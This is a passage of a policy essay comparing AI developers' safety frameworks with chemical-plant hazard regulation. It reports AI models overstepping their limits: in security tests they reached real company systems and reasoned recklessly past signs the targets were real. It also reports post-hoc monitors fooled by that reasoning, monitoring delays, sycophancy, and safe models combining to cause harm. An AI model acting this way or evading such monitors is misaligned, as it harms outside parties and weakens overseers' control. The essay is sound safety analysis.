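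OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. Anthropic's models were tested in an environment built by a partner company, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that they should break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information, but it had not told them which systems were off limits. It had also switched off the safeguards it adds to its commercial products, as is normal when a developer wants to measure everything a model can do.

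All of this is reasonable if the only computers within reach are fictional. It became dangerous with a live connection, much as Morton's dye recipe became dangerous when it was made in a larger kettle with too little cooling.

Cyber capability is a standard tracked category, and Anthropic was measuring it when the incidents happened. But the models' skill was not the main problem. Anthropic found that the models had used basic techniques and had not exploited any complex vulnerabilities, so a much less capable model might have done similar damage. Anthropic also could not have learned from any cyber test score that the test environment was online.

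The risk assessments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to released models and only in some cases to models the company uses internally. A framework built around release can easily miss an accident during testing, before anyone has decided whether a model is safe to release.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. Within two months, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when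 the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

A separate incident supports the revised explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot have been the whole problem.

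Anthropic already knew of the hazard in the sense that it had reported milder versions of both behaviours. But it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted systems. In simulated runs of such an exercise, which it has since built, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct, and the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the test software is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

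A rule about the conditions for running a model, such as a requirement to confirm first that the test environment is sealed, might have prevented the four incidents, but adding another capability to the list would not have. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Models that are acceptable alone

The closest match to incompatible chemicals is harm that arises when several models interact, although each would pass a safety test alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated a simple version in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, first circulated in 2024. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. The capable model handled only the innocent-looking parts of a task, and the weaker one did the rest. Together, the two models produced insecure code and manipulative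 messages far more often than either did alone.

Other researchers have studied systems in which several AI agents divide up a job and message each other. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov exposed such systems to hostile web content. When the agents used GPT-4o, the systems ran harmful code in more than half of the trials. Some attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted the same kind of trick or refused to do anything harmful. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues divided the wider problem into coordination failures, conflict between agents, and collusion against people's interests.

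Anthropic found a related problem in 2026 when it checked whether its monitoring would have caught its security incidents. Some of its monitors are AI models that review another model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that works well on most models can therefore fail on one whose reasoning is convincing, and a developer can discover this only by testing the two together. Other monitors, built to block such actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

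There is much less evidence from real events. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working alone. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a model could find notes from other agents explaining what to do. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38 percent of runs.

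Frontier safety frameworks mostly assess one model at a time. Every tier of risk in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, describes what a single model can do, sometimes with tools. This focus is understandable because a developer can test and control its own model, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for a combination of models. At Whitehall Leather, one company owned the tank and ordered both chemicals, whereas when someone combines models from two developers, each developer may see only its own model's part of the activity.

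Adding "interaction between models" to a framework would at least require a developer to examine the problem, but it would not specify which of the many possible combinations to test. EPA faced the same difficulty with reactive chemicals.

### The answers compared

| Case | Known beforehand? | Covered by a tracked category? | Reason for the gap | Would a longer list have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
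| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Yes, and staff had discussed it | No | It was a behaviour, not a dangerous skill, and OpenAI had no release test for it | Yes, if it named sycophancy; keeping persuasion would probably not have been enough |
| Sexualised images from Grok | Yes, for years | No | The harm was below the level that frameworks address | Yes |
| Security tests that reached real systems | Partly: milder forms of the behaviour, but not this combination | Partly: cyber skill, but not the test conditions | The danger depended on a live connection and unclear instructions | Not a longer list of capabilities; a rule about test conditions might have |
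| Interacting models | Yes, in research | Mostly no | Frameworks assess one model at a time | A little, by making someone responsible for looking |

All four hazards were at least partly known before they caused trouble or could have caused it. This resembles the chemical record, but it is weak evidence that most AI hazards are known, because a search for well-documented cases will find dangers that people already know how to recognise. A wholly new kind of harm might be missing from the records or appear under the wrong name.

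The gaps differ more in their causes than in what was known about them. A longer list would have worked well for the Grok images and reasonably well for sycophancy. It would have helped much less with the security tests and interacting models, where the danger came from the conditions and combinations in which the models were used.

### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover cases like these. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, and none of these four cases came close to its threshold for severe harm. They also didn't reach the lower threshold in OpenAI's newer framework, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

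This is a strong reply. Nobody criticises OSHA's PSM Standard for failing to prevent falls from ladders, because OSHA has other rules for those. It was fair to criticise the standard's record on reactive chemicals because Congress had told OSHA to cover highly reactive substances, and the accidents were of the kind the standard was supposed to prevent. xAI's framework had no mandate to prevent sexual images. In this respect the case against the chemical lists is much better than the case against the AI frameworks.

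Developers also have other ways to deal with lesser harms. OpenAI has usage rules, guidelines for how its models should behave, tests of how they answer questions about suicide and health, and an incident response plan that is deliberately broader than its frameworks. The company began withdrawing the GPT-4o update four days after starting to release it, and a formal threshold might not have made the withdrawal any faster. Adding every harm to a framework could also distract staff from biological weapons and other dangers where a single mistake might be irreversible.

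But part of the reply depends on whether the other policies work. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test to enforce them. xAI had a policy on refusing harmful requests, yet Grok still produced millions of sexualised images. A developer may be right to leave a hazard out of its framework, but it then needs to show that another policy covers the hazard and that someone checks whether that policy works.

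Some companies also define the severity bar less clearly than OpenAI does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies it assessed less than 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company has not defined "severe", outsiders cannot easily check its claim that an event was not severe enough.

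### What lesser harms can show about catastrophes

A catastrophic hazard would be unlikely to escape a list in the way the Grok images did. Frameworks left the images out because the harm was too small by the frameworks' own standards, and that reason would not exclude a hazard that could kill thousands. The case shows that such lists are narrow, which their authors freely admit.

The GPT-4o update is more informative. OpenAI combined several changes that had looked good separately, had no test for the trait that resulted, and gave more weight to favourable scores than to its testers' unease. The same mistakes could let a more serious trait through a release process, such as a tendency to deceive people or to cheat on difficult tasks.

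Sycophancy also raises a problem with how frameworks count harm, because a threshold based on single incidents can exclude a large harm if it is spread over enough people. OpenAI's newer framework sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's behaviour contributed to the deaths of one in every 10,000 of the 1.2 million people whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning. Each of the resulting 120 deaths would be a separate event, so none would meet the threshold. There is no good evidence that anything like this has happened.

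The security tests come closest to the catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent. The models reached a few companies and, in what Anthropic initially described as the most serious case, a database with several hundred rows of real data. The misconfiguration itself put no limit on the harm, which depended on the models' capabilities and on which systems they happened to find. The same mistake could do far more harm with a model that has critical cyber capabilities, as Astra does.

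For this reason, chemical safety rules treat near misses, such as Morton's overheated batches, as important evidence. By the same logic, a developer should judge an incident by both the harm it caused and the harm it could plausibly have caused.

It is still unclear whether interacting models could cause a catastrophe. The experiments show that safety tests on individual models can miss harmful combinations, but the harms in the experiments were modest, and researchers set most of them up on purpose.

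### Counting incidents by category

A proper version of this test would sort hundreds of incidents by tracked category, as the CSB sorted accidents by chemical. The public databases do not seem to be set up for that. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Grok images, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), classifies the event as an incident because it harmed the rights and dignity of the people shown. This explanation does not address whether xAI's framework covered the hazard. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

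The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, has a similar limitation. MIT researchers have sorted its entries into seven broad domains of risk, and some of the narrower headings, such as cyberattacks and weapons, match the tracked categories roughly enough that they could support an approximate count. But news reports tend to cover events that are visible and easy to describe, so the count would overrepresent embarrassing chatbot errors and include few failures inside laboratories. Anthropic's incidents became public only because the company searched its own records and published what it found.

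Anyone doing the count would also need to know which version of a framework was in force on the day of each incident. OpenAI, for example, changed its list nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some incidents would also be hard to classify. Anthropic's were described as mainly an operational failure in July, but as partly an alignment failure by September.

Developers probably keep the best records themselves. OpenAI investigates possible safety incidents under its internal response plan and decides which ones it must report to the authorities. OSHA was in a similar position in the 1990s, when it had most of the reactive accidents on file but had not labeled any of them as reactive. Developers could easily avoid repeating that mistake by stating, for every incident they disclose, whether a tracked category covered the hazard at the time.

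## Defining hazards by a measurable property

A rule can define hazards by a threshold on a measurable property instead of naming them one by one. OSHA's PSM Standard, for example, defines flammable liquids as those with a flash point below 100°F (37.8°C), as OSHA explained in 2013. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. An employer that starts using a new solvent can measure its flash point to find out whether the standard applies, even if OSHA is unaware of the solvent.

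### Heat and speed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested in 2002 that OSHA define a class of "highly reactive substances" in a similar way. The class would include mixtures as well as single chemicals. As an example, the board proposed a test based on the heat of reaction (the energy a reaction gives off per gram of material), with a threshold of 100 calories per gram. It added that heat and total pressure together might be a better guide than heat alone.

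One calorie warms a gram of water by 1°C. Many organic liquids need only about half as much heat, so 100 calories per gram could warm them by roughly 200°C if no heat escaped. At Morton, the dye started to break down only about 40 degrees above the planned final temperature.

The heat of reaction does not show how quickly the energy comes out. A cooling system can easily remove heat that a reaction releases over a week, but the same heat released in a minute may burst the vessel. A second measure, instantaneous power density, takes account of speed. Chemists multiply the energy of the reaction by its initial rate at 250°C and give the result in watts per millilitre. The NFPA added this measure to its rating system in 1996, with these bands:

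| NFPA rating | Instantaneous power density (watts per millilitre) |
|---|---|
| 4 | More than 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 to 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 10 |
| 0 | Less than 0.01 |

A regulator could use one of the bands as a threshold, although the CSB's proposal did not include them and the NFPA designed its ratings for firefighters.

Suppose a plant heats a mixture that can release 80 calories (about 335 joules) per gram. The mixture weighs one gram per millilitre, and at 250°C the reaction initially uses up 0.2 percent of it per second. The power density is 335 × 0.002, or about 0.67 watts per millilitre. The mixture has a rating of 1, so a rule that applied only from 100 calories per gram or from a rating of 2 would not cover it.

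Then rust from an old pipe gets into the tank and makes the reaction a hundred times faster. The power density rises to 67 watts per millilitre, which gives a rating of 2. The heat of reaction is still 80 calories per gram, because a catalyst changes the reaction's speed but not the total energy released. A different contaminant might start a second reaction. If that released another 150 calories per gram, the total would be 230, more than twice the threshold.

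A laboratory could measure either change only if someone thought to add the contaminant to the sample. The CSB acknowledged that its test might not account for unexpected chemicals or catalysts, and at Napp the unexpected contaminant was water.

### New Jersey's rule

In July 2003, New Jersey, where both Napp and Morton had their plants, adopted a rule based partly on heat of reaction under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, a 1986 law that protects people living near chemical plants. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act Program* (2003) explains that the state had first planned an ordinary list. But a list of every chemical that might react dangerously when mixed with others would have been extremely long, and the right threshold quantity for each would have depended on the rest of the mixture.

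The state settled on a short list combined with a measurement. The *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act Program* rules of August 2003 name 30 individual substances. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for most of them and 5,000 pounds for three hydrosulfites, including the sodium hydrosulfite that Napp was blending. For mixtures, the rules list 43 functional groups, which are arrangements of atoms that give the molecules containing them similar properties. One example is the linked pair of oxygen atoms in a peroxide. The department took the groups from *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, so it could cover thousands of possible reactions without naming each one.

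The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Extraordinarily hazardous substance list* applies to a mixture if a company combines the ingredients on purpose, at least one reactant, product or by-product contains a listed functional group, and the reaction gives off at least 100 calories per gram. The company can measure the heat released, calculate it or look it up. It must consider temperatures up to 400°C or the highest the vessel could reach, whichever is lower.

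The more heat a mixture releases per gram, the lower its threshold quantity, which is the amount a plant can hold before the rule applies. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Threshold quantity determination*, a company must generally assume that the vessel is full, even if it instructs operators to fill the vessel halfway. The company can get an exemption by showing that a runaway reaction is impossible in both normal and abnormal conditions, but an independent engineer or certified laboratory must verify the evidence.

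Companies also can't lower the figure by diluting the mixture, because they must leave solvents and other substances that do not react out of the calculation. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Guidance on Hazard Assessment for Reactive Hazard Substances (RHSs) and RHS Mixtures* (2004) gives the example of a reactor containing 43 percent vinyl chloride and 57 percent water. The reaction releases 405 calories per gram of vinyl chloride, but only 174 per gram of the total contents. Adding enough water would bring the second figure below 100 without changing the amount of vinyl chloride.

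Under New Jersey's rule, a company whose operators add an ingredient gradually must calculate the heat of reaction as if they had added it all at once. The calculated heat would therefore have been the same for the gradual method of Morton's English researchers and the riskier one used in Paterson. Morton's ortho-nitrochlorobenzene belongs to one of the listed groups, so the rule would at least have required the company to calculate how much heat its process could release.

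The requirement that companies mix the chemicals on purpose would exclude an accident like the one at Whitehall Leather, and probably many of the others in the CSB's study that involved incompatible chemicals. The rule would cover Napp's sodium hydrosulfite mainly because the state had listed it as an individual substance.

### Objections and results in New Jersey

Companies called the threshold of 100 calories per gram arbitrary. The state replied that the NFPA used the same number to identify substances that react violently with water. That is a weak reason, since most of the mixtures in question react with something other than water. The state also calculated that this much heat could make the contents of a vessel decompose or react uncontrollably, which is a better reason. A mixture that releases 99 calories per gram is still hardly safer than one that releases 100, but any numerical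 threshold has this problem.

DuPont supported the heat test only as a way to decide which processes needed further study, because heat alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a reaction is. The state's rule largely works that way, since a company above the threshold has to collect more detailed data and analyse what could go wrong.

Several companies also objected to the cost, saying that many firms would have to test 20 or more process streams at $3,000 each, or at least $60,000 in total. The state responded by accepting a simpler test that cost about $500 to $1,000, which would reduce the total for 20 streams to between $10,000 and $20,000. A company found to be above the threshold might then need a fuller test for about $2,500.

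Industry groups argued that the law allowed New Jersey to regulate only specific substances with specific quantities. The state answered that functional groups and a table of quantities were still a list. EPA had taken a much narrower view of its own instruction to list substances. New Jersey's approach suggests that a list can include a formula, although a court might read the federal law differently.

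It is hard to say how many sites the reactive part of the rule covers. In 2003 the department expected its expanded list to bring in about 40 more facilities, which unions thought was far too few. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Annual TCPA Fee Schedule Report for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* counts 88 facilities paying the full fee across the whole programme in October 2023, with 128 processes. The New Jersey Register's *Notice of Availability of Annual TCPA Fee Schedule Report* (2017) gives 95 facilities and 134 processes. Both counts combine reactive hazards with toxic and flammable ones.

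There is also little evidence about whether the rule has prevented accidents. CSB chair Carolyn Merritt praised it as "life-saving action" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2003), but that was more than a year before companies had to comply. Ten years later, OSHA was still asking New Jersey employers whether the rule had protected their workers from reactive hazards (Primatech, *OSHA RFI*). Accident counts may never show whether it works, because the CSB found about eight serious reactive accidents a year nationwide, and one state might need decades of data to show an improvement.

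### Training compute

The closest equivalent in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

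California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that addresses the catastrophic harms listed in the law.

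A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but about a quarter of California's.

Training compute is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and regulators can check it against records of the computers used. A model's poor performance on a test does not change it. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models, so a compute threshold focuses oversight on the largest developers and exempts most small ones.

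Compute measures the effort that went into a model, so its link to danger is much less direct than that of the heat of reaction, which measures the energy that can burst a vessel. The link also changes as developers find better methods. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the model in the example 16 months later with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold, so the presumption would not apply to the new model.

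Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can widen the gap. Training the smaller model would take 2.4 × 10²³ operations if it had 20 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, a hundredth of the original figure. It would probably lose some of the larger model's abilities, but it might keep the dangerous ones if the developer concentrated on them.

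The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that efficient training can produce a strong model with relatively little compute. Its V3 model used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

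Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. An attacker can often tell which attempt worked, so paying for more attempts can make a mediocre model dangerous. Giving the model a web browser or hacking software can have a similar effect. Neither the extra attempts nor the tools increase the model's training compute.

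European lawmakers allowed for some of these problems. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose the risks in question, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its capabilities, its tools and how many people use it. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. These reviews should help keep the law from going out of date as OSHA's list did, but the legislature doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

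### Task length and help to novices

A better index would measure what a model can do, such as the length of the tasks it can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. It fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length and defined the model's time horizon as the length at which the rate fell to 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

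The time horizon reflects efficiency gains that compute doesn't, because a better-trained model gets a higher score even if its training used few operations. It also gives some indication of how long a model might work without human help. But the result depends on the success rate the tester chooses. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. Models also did worse on messier tasks, which are more like ordinary work.

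Measurements can also be imprecise. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours. METR explained that it had too few tasks hard enough to measure the model well. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, METR could not have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it. Testers can write longer tasks, but timing each one means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on it.

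A model's time horizon also doesn't show whether its abilities are dangerous. A model that can find a serious security hole in ten minutes may be more dangerous than one that can spend a week reorganising a company's accounts. During Anthropic's security tests, its models needed only basic techniques to enter real companies' systems.

Measuring how much a model helps novices comes closer to the harm itself. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary sources such as the internet, then compare their results. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on this kind of help. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average with the model, about 2.5 times the 25 percent average for those using only the internet.

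Even this result is hard to turn into a threshold. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the largest possible improvement is fourfold when the comparison group scores 25 percent, but only twofold when it scores 50 percent. A rule that applied when a model tripled people's scores could never apply in the second case. A written plan is also much easier to produce than a weapon, since people with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. Experiments that follow novices through real laboratory work are better evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and for safety and legal reasons researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous steps.

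A regulator could reduce the cost by using compute to decide which models need such a trial, much as New Jersey uses functional groups to decide which mixtures need a heat calculation. The regulator would also need a way to cover small models that perform unusually well, such as the Commission's power to designate them. Someone would have to find those models by testing below the threshold, before any law required their developers to do so.

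## Defining hazards by analysing each system

A measured threshold can miss a dangerous reaction if nobody thinks to test the right mixture. The second proposal in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study, which the board called performance-based, is meant to avoid this by having experts assess the whole process. The PSM Standard would apply if they found that an accident could be catastrophic.

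The experts would consider the chemicals, the conditions in which they might react, and the site and its surroundings. They would also decide how complex the study needed to be, so a small mixing job might need less analysis than a large reactor. Under this proposal, the hazard analysis would determine which plants the standard covered.

The board also suggested exempting processes whose design would contain a runaway reaction, for example with blast walls or an adequate emergency relief system. This would reward companies for building safer plants, but a company could escape the rule by overestimating its own safeguards. To prevent that, a regulator can tell the experts to assume that some or all safeguards fail.

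### One deviation in one reactor

The best-known way to do this is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. OSHA accepts it for the hazard analysis that the PSM Standard requires. A team of engineers and plant operators divides the process into sections and writes down what each section should do. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "as well as" with quantities such as flow and temperature to list deviations. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and which safeguards would prevent an accident.

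In T2 Laboratories' reactor, for example, the cooling jacket had to remove heat from a reaction that ran at about 177°C, so an obvious deviation to consider is "no cooling". A stuck valve, a blocked pipe or a failure of the city water supply could cause it. The mixture would then get hotter, the reaction would speed up and the pressure would rise.

The possible safeguards were an operator who might notice the problem and a safety disk that opened at 400 pounds per square inch. The team would have to decide whether either could act in time. If the temperature rose by 2°C a minute, it would take 11 minutes to go from 177°C to 199°C, where the second, more violent reaction began, and less if the reaction sped up. Without a backup for the cooling water, the operator could have done little in that time. The team would probably have recommended a backup and a disk that opened at a lower pressure.

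To reach that conclusion, the team would have needed to know what happened above 199°C, and T2's owners apparently did not. A HAZOP can prompt people to ask what a hotter mixture would do, but they usually need a test or published research to answer. The CSB observed that effective hazard analysis depends more on data for reactive processes than for ordinary ones. Yet only three of the five companies its investigators visited used reactivity test data in their hazard analyses.

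The same team would go on to other deviations, such as these:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cooling | Mineral deposits in the jacket | Later batches run hotter than earlier ones | Does anyone check how fast the jacket removes heat? |
| More heat | An operator leaves the heating on too long | The reaction outpaces the cooling | Does the heating switch off by itself? |
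| Water as well as the ingredients | A leak in the jacket wall | The sodium reacts violently with the water | How would anyone detect a leak? |

Napp's managers needed to ask the last of these questions about their blender, which also had a water-filled jacket.

### Reviewing changes

A hazard analysis describes a process as it was at the time of the study. The PSM Standard therefore requires a covered employer to review any change to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making it, except replacement with an equivalent. The review must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and how long it will last. Someone must authorise the change, and the employer must train the affected workers before they restart the process.

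Such a review should catch changes like Morton's move to larger kettles in 1996. A reviewer could have calculated from the dimensions of the two kettles that the larger one had less cooling surface per gallon, and then asked whether it could still adequately cool a batch that gave off as much heat per gallon as before.

For reactive processes, the CSB noted that companies should also review changes in temperature, concentration, raw materials and process time. It found that poor change review had contributed to several accidents. But the industry guidance available in 2002 did not explain which changes required companies to reassess the chemistry. A plant makes small changes all the time and cannot study each one in depth, so someone has to judge which ones matter before knowing what a study would find.

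### Applying system analysis to AI

HAZOP doesn't transfer easily to AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered HAZOP but decided against it because it assumes that each part of a process has a clear purpose and that nothing in the process is working against the operators. They mainly used newer methods, including system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA after concluding that many accidents in complex systems happen without any component breaking. These accidents happen when the parts interact unsafely, or when the people and software in charge fail to keep the system within safe limits.

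Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can read and write confidential code and use the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as the agent sending secret code to outsiders.
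2. They draw a map of who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. They take each command in turn and ask whether it could be dangerous if a controller did not give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or kept it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out what could cause each of these failures.

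One command in this case is an order to shut the agent down. In stage 3, the analysts note that it would be dangerous if the safety team gave this order too late. In stage 4, they look for reasons why the team might delay. Mylius found that staff might be under pressure to finish important research, and that the security team might lack the authority to overrule the research managers. Mylius also found that the agent could persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious, and that a command to clear the agent's memory could fail without anyone checking whether it had worked.

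These findings differ from the results of a capability test, which might show how well the agent can hide stolen data but not whether the security team has the authority to shut it down.

It is less clear that STPA found causes that other methods would miss. Mylius compared the results with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same case, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The STPA study was longer and more detailed, so it naturally found more, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same things. A fairer test would give the same system to two equally skilled teams, one using STPA and the other an ordinary expert workshop, and compare the hazards they found. Mylius recommends that AI companies pilot STPA and compare its results with those of their current methods.

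Mylius cites some evidence from outside AI safety, a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of one of the company's services. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small amount of work, although it's easier to recognise which defects mattered after the incidents have happened.

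Carlucci and colleagues extended the approach to a whole AI company, which they modelled on public documents from several developers. They first checked whether the published safety frameworks described a complete system of control, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents allowed someone to expand a model's use within the company before a full audit, but named nobody with the authority to cut it back. These are gaps in what outsiders can check, since the company may well have such a person without mentioning it.

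The same study found that delays can make a sensible safeguard useless. Public documents described a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent taking one action every ten seconds could take 180 actions. A monitor might correctly identify a harmful action and still alert the safety team after the damage was done.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for ways safeguards could weaken even when everyone was doing their job. A company might gradually allow more exceptions to its access rules, switch off alarms that never seem to detect anything, and leave its review procedures unchanged while the agents write more and more code. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but all of them would reduce the company's safety margin at the same time. The researchers had no internal data, so they could not tell whether this was happening anywhere.

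STPA would have been useful for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which the models reached real companies because a test environment was online by mistake. An analyst would have asked what could happen if nobody cut off the internet connection, and whether anyone would notice. The analyst could have asked this without discovering a new capability or predicting the models' behaviour, although it is easy to pick out the right question afterwards from the hundreds an analysis can produce.

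### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's safety framework includes its own form of system analysis. The current version appears to be version 2, dated 7 April 2026, which Meta renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It starts with catastrophic outcomes and works back to the threat scenarios that could cause them. For each scenario, Meta identifies the capabilities or tendencies a model would need, then tests whether the model could contribute substantially to the scenario.

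One of the outcomes is fraud on a scale that causes many casualties or major financial losses. In the matching scenario, an AI system finds victims, gains their trust over long conversations and moves their money, all much more cheaply than people could. Meta would therefore need to test whether a model could run tens of thousands of realistic accounts or get around controls on money laundering. A developer that started from hacking skills, as OpenAI does in its cybersecurity thresholds, might not think to test for these abilities.

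Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes change less than the capabilities that might cause them. This is reasonable, since people would want to prevent a mass poisoning whatever method a future model made possible. But Meta still uses a list of eight outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. A model that might cause a disaster not on the list gets a full assessment only after someone at Meta identifies that kind of disaster.

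Meta holds workshops with internal and external experts to find new outcomes, and designs new tests if the experts identify any. It says it also draws on published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. It admits that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Meta can also assign a model its highest risk level if the model uniquely enables a threat scenario by creating new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot properly estimate. This is more cautious than waiting until the risks can be measured well, but Meta has to notice them first.

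Meta requires any new outcome to meet four criteria, which closely resemble OpenAI's. Measurability is not a separate criterion, but Meta counts an outcome as plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate. It classes nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI control of physical machines such as drone swarms, as emerging risks for further study, partly because its methods for testing them are not mature. Like OpenAI, Meta can therefore leave out a serious danger that it doesn't know how to test for.

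Meta treats loss of control, which it added in version 2, differently. It decided that it could not foresee every disaster that might follow if people lost control of an AI system, so it looks at people's ability to evaluate a model before using it and to monitor it afterwards, both of which they need to stay in control. This is close to the reasoning behind STPA, because Meta can study how monitoring might fail without knowing what harm would follow.

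Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in an announcement the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The coverage trigger is certainly wider. In 2025 the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and now it is usually enough that the model could contribute substantially to one. But the duties became less strict. Meta changed the instruction for a model at the highest level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction one level down from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta must still reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower before release, and it decides for itself whether it has done so.

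Meta also has a form of change review. It publishes a new report when, for example, it gives a released model new tools that materially improve its abilities in one of the risk areas. If Meta considers a change minor, it presumes the risk level stays the same. Muse Spark Contemplating was a significant change because it is a version of Muse Spark in which several agents work on a problem together. Meta tested this version in its three risk areas and concluded in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that the risk levels had not changed.

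Testing the agents together was sensible, since models that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. But Meta reported results only for the three areas already on its list. A reviewer at a chemical plant would also ask whether the change had introduced a hazard that the original analysis did not include.

### The European Union's open search

The European Union's Code of Practice explicitly requires this kind of search. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the people who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

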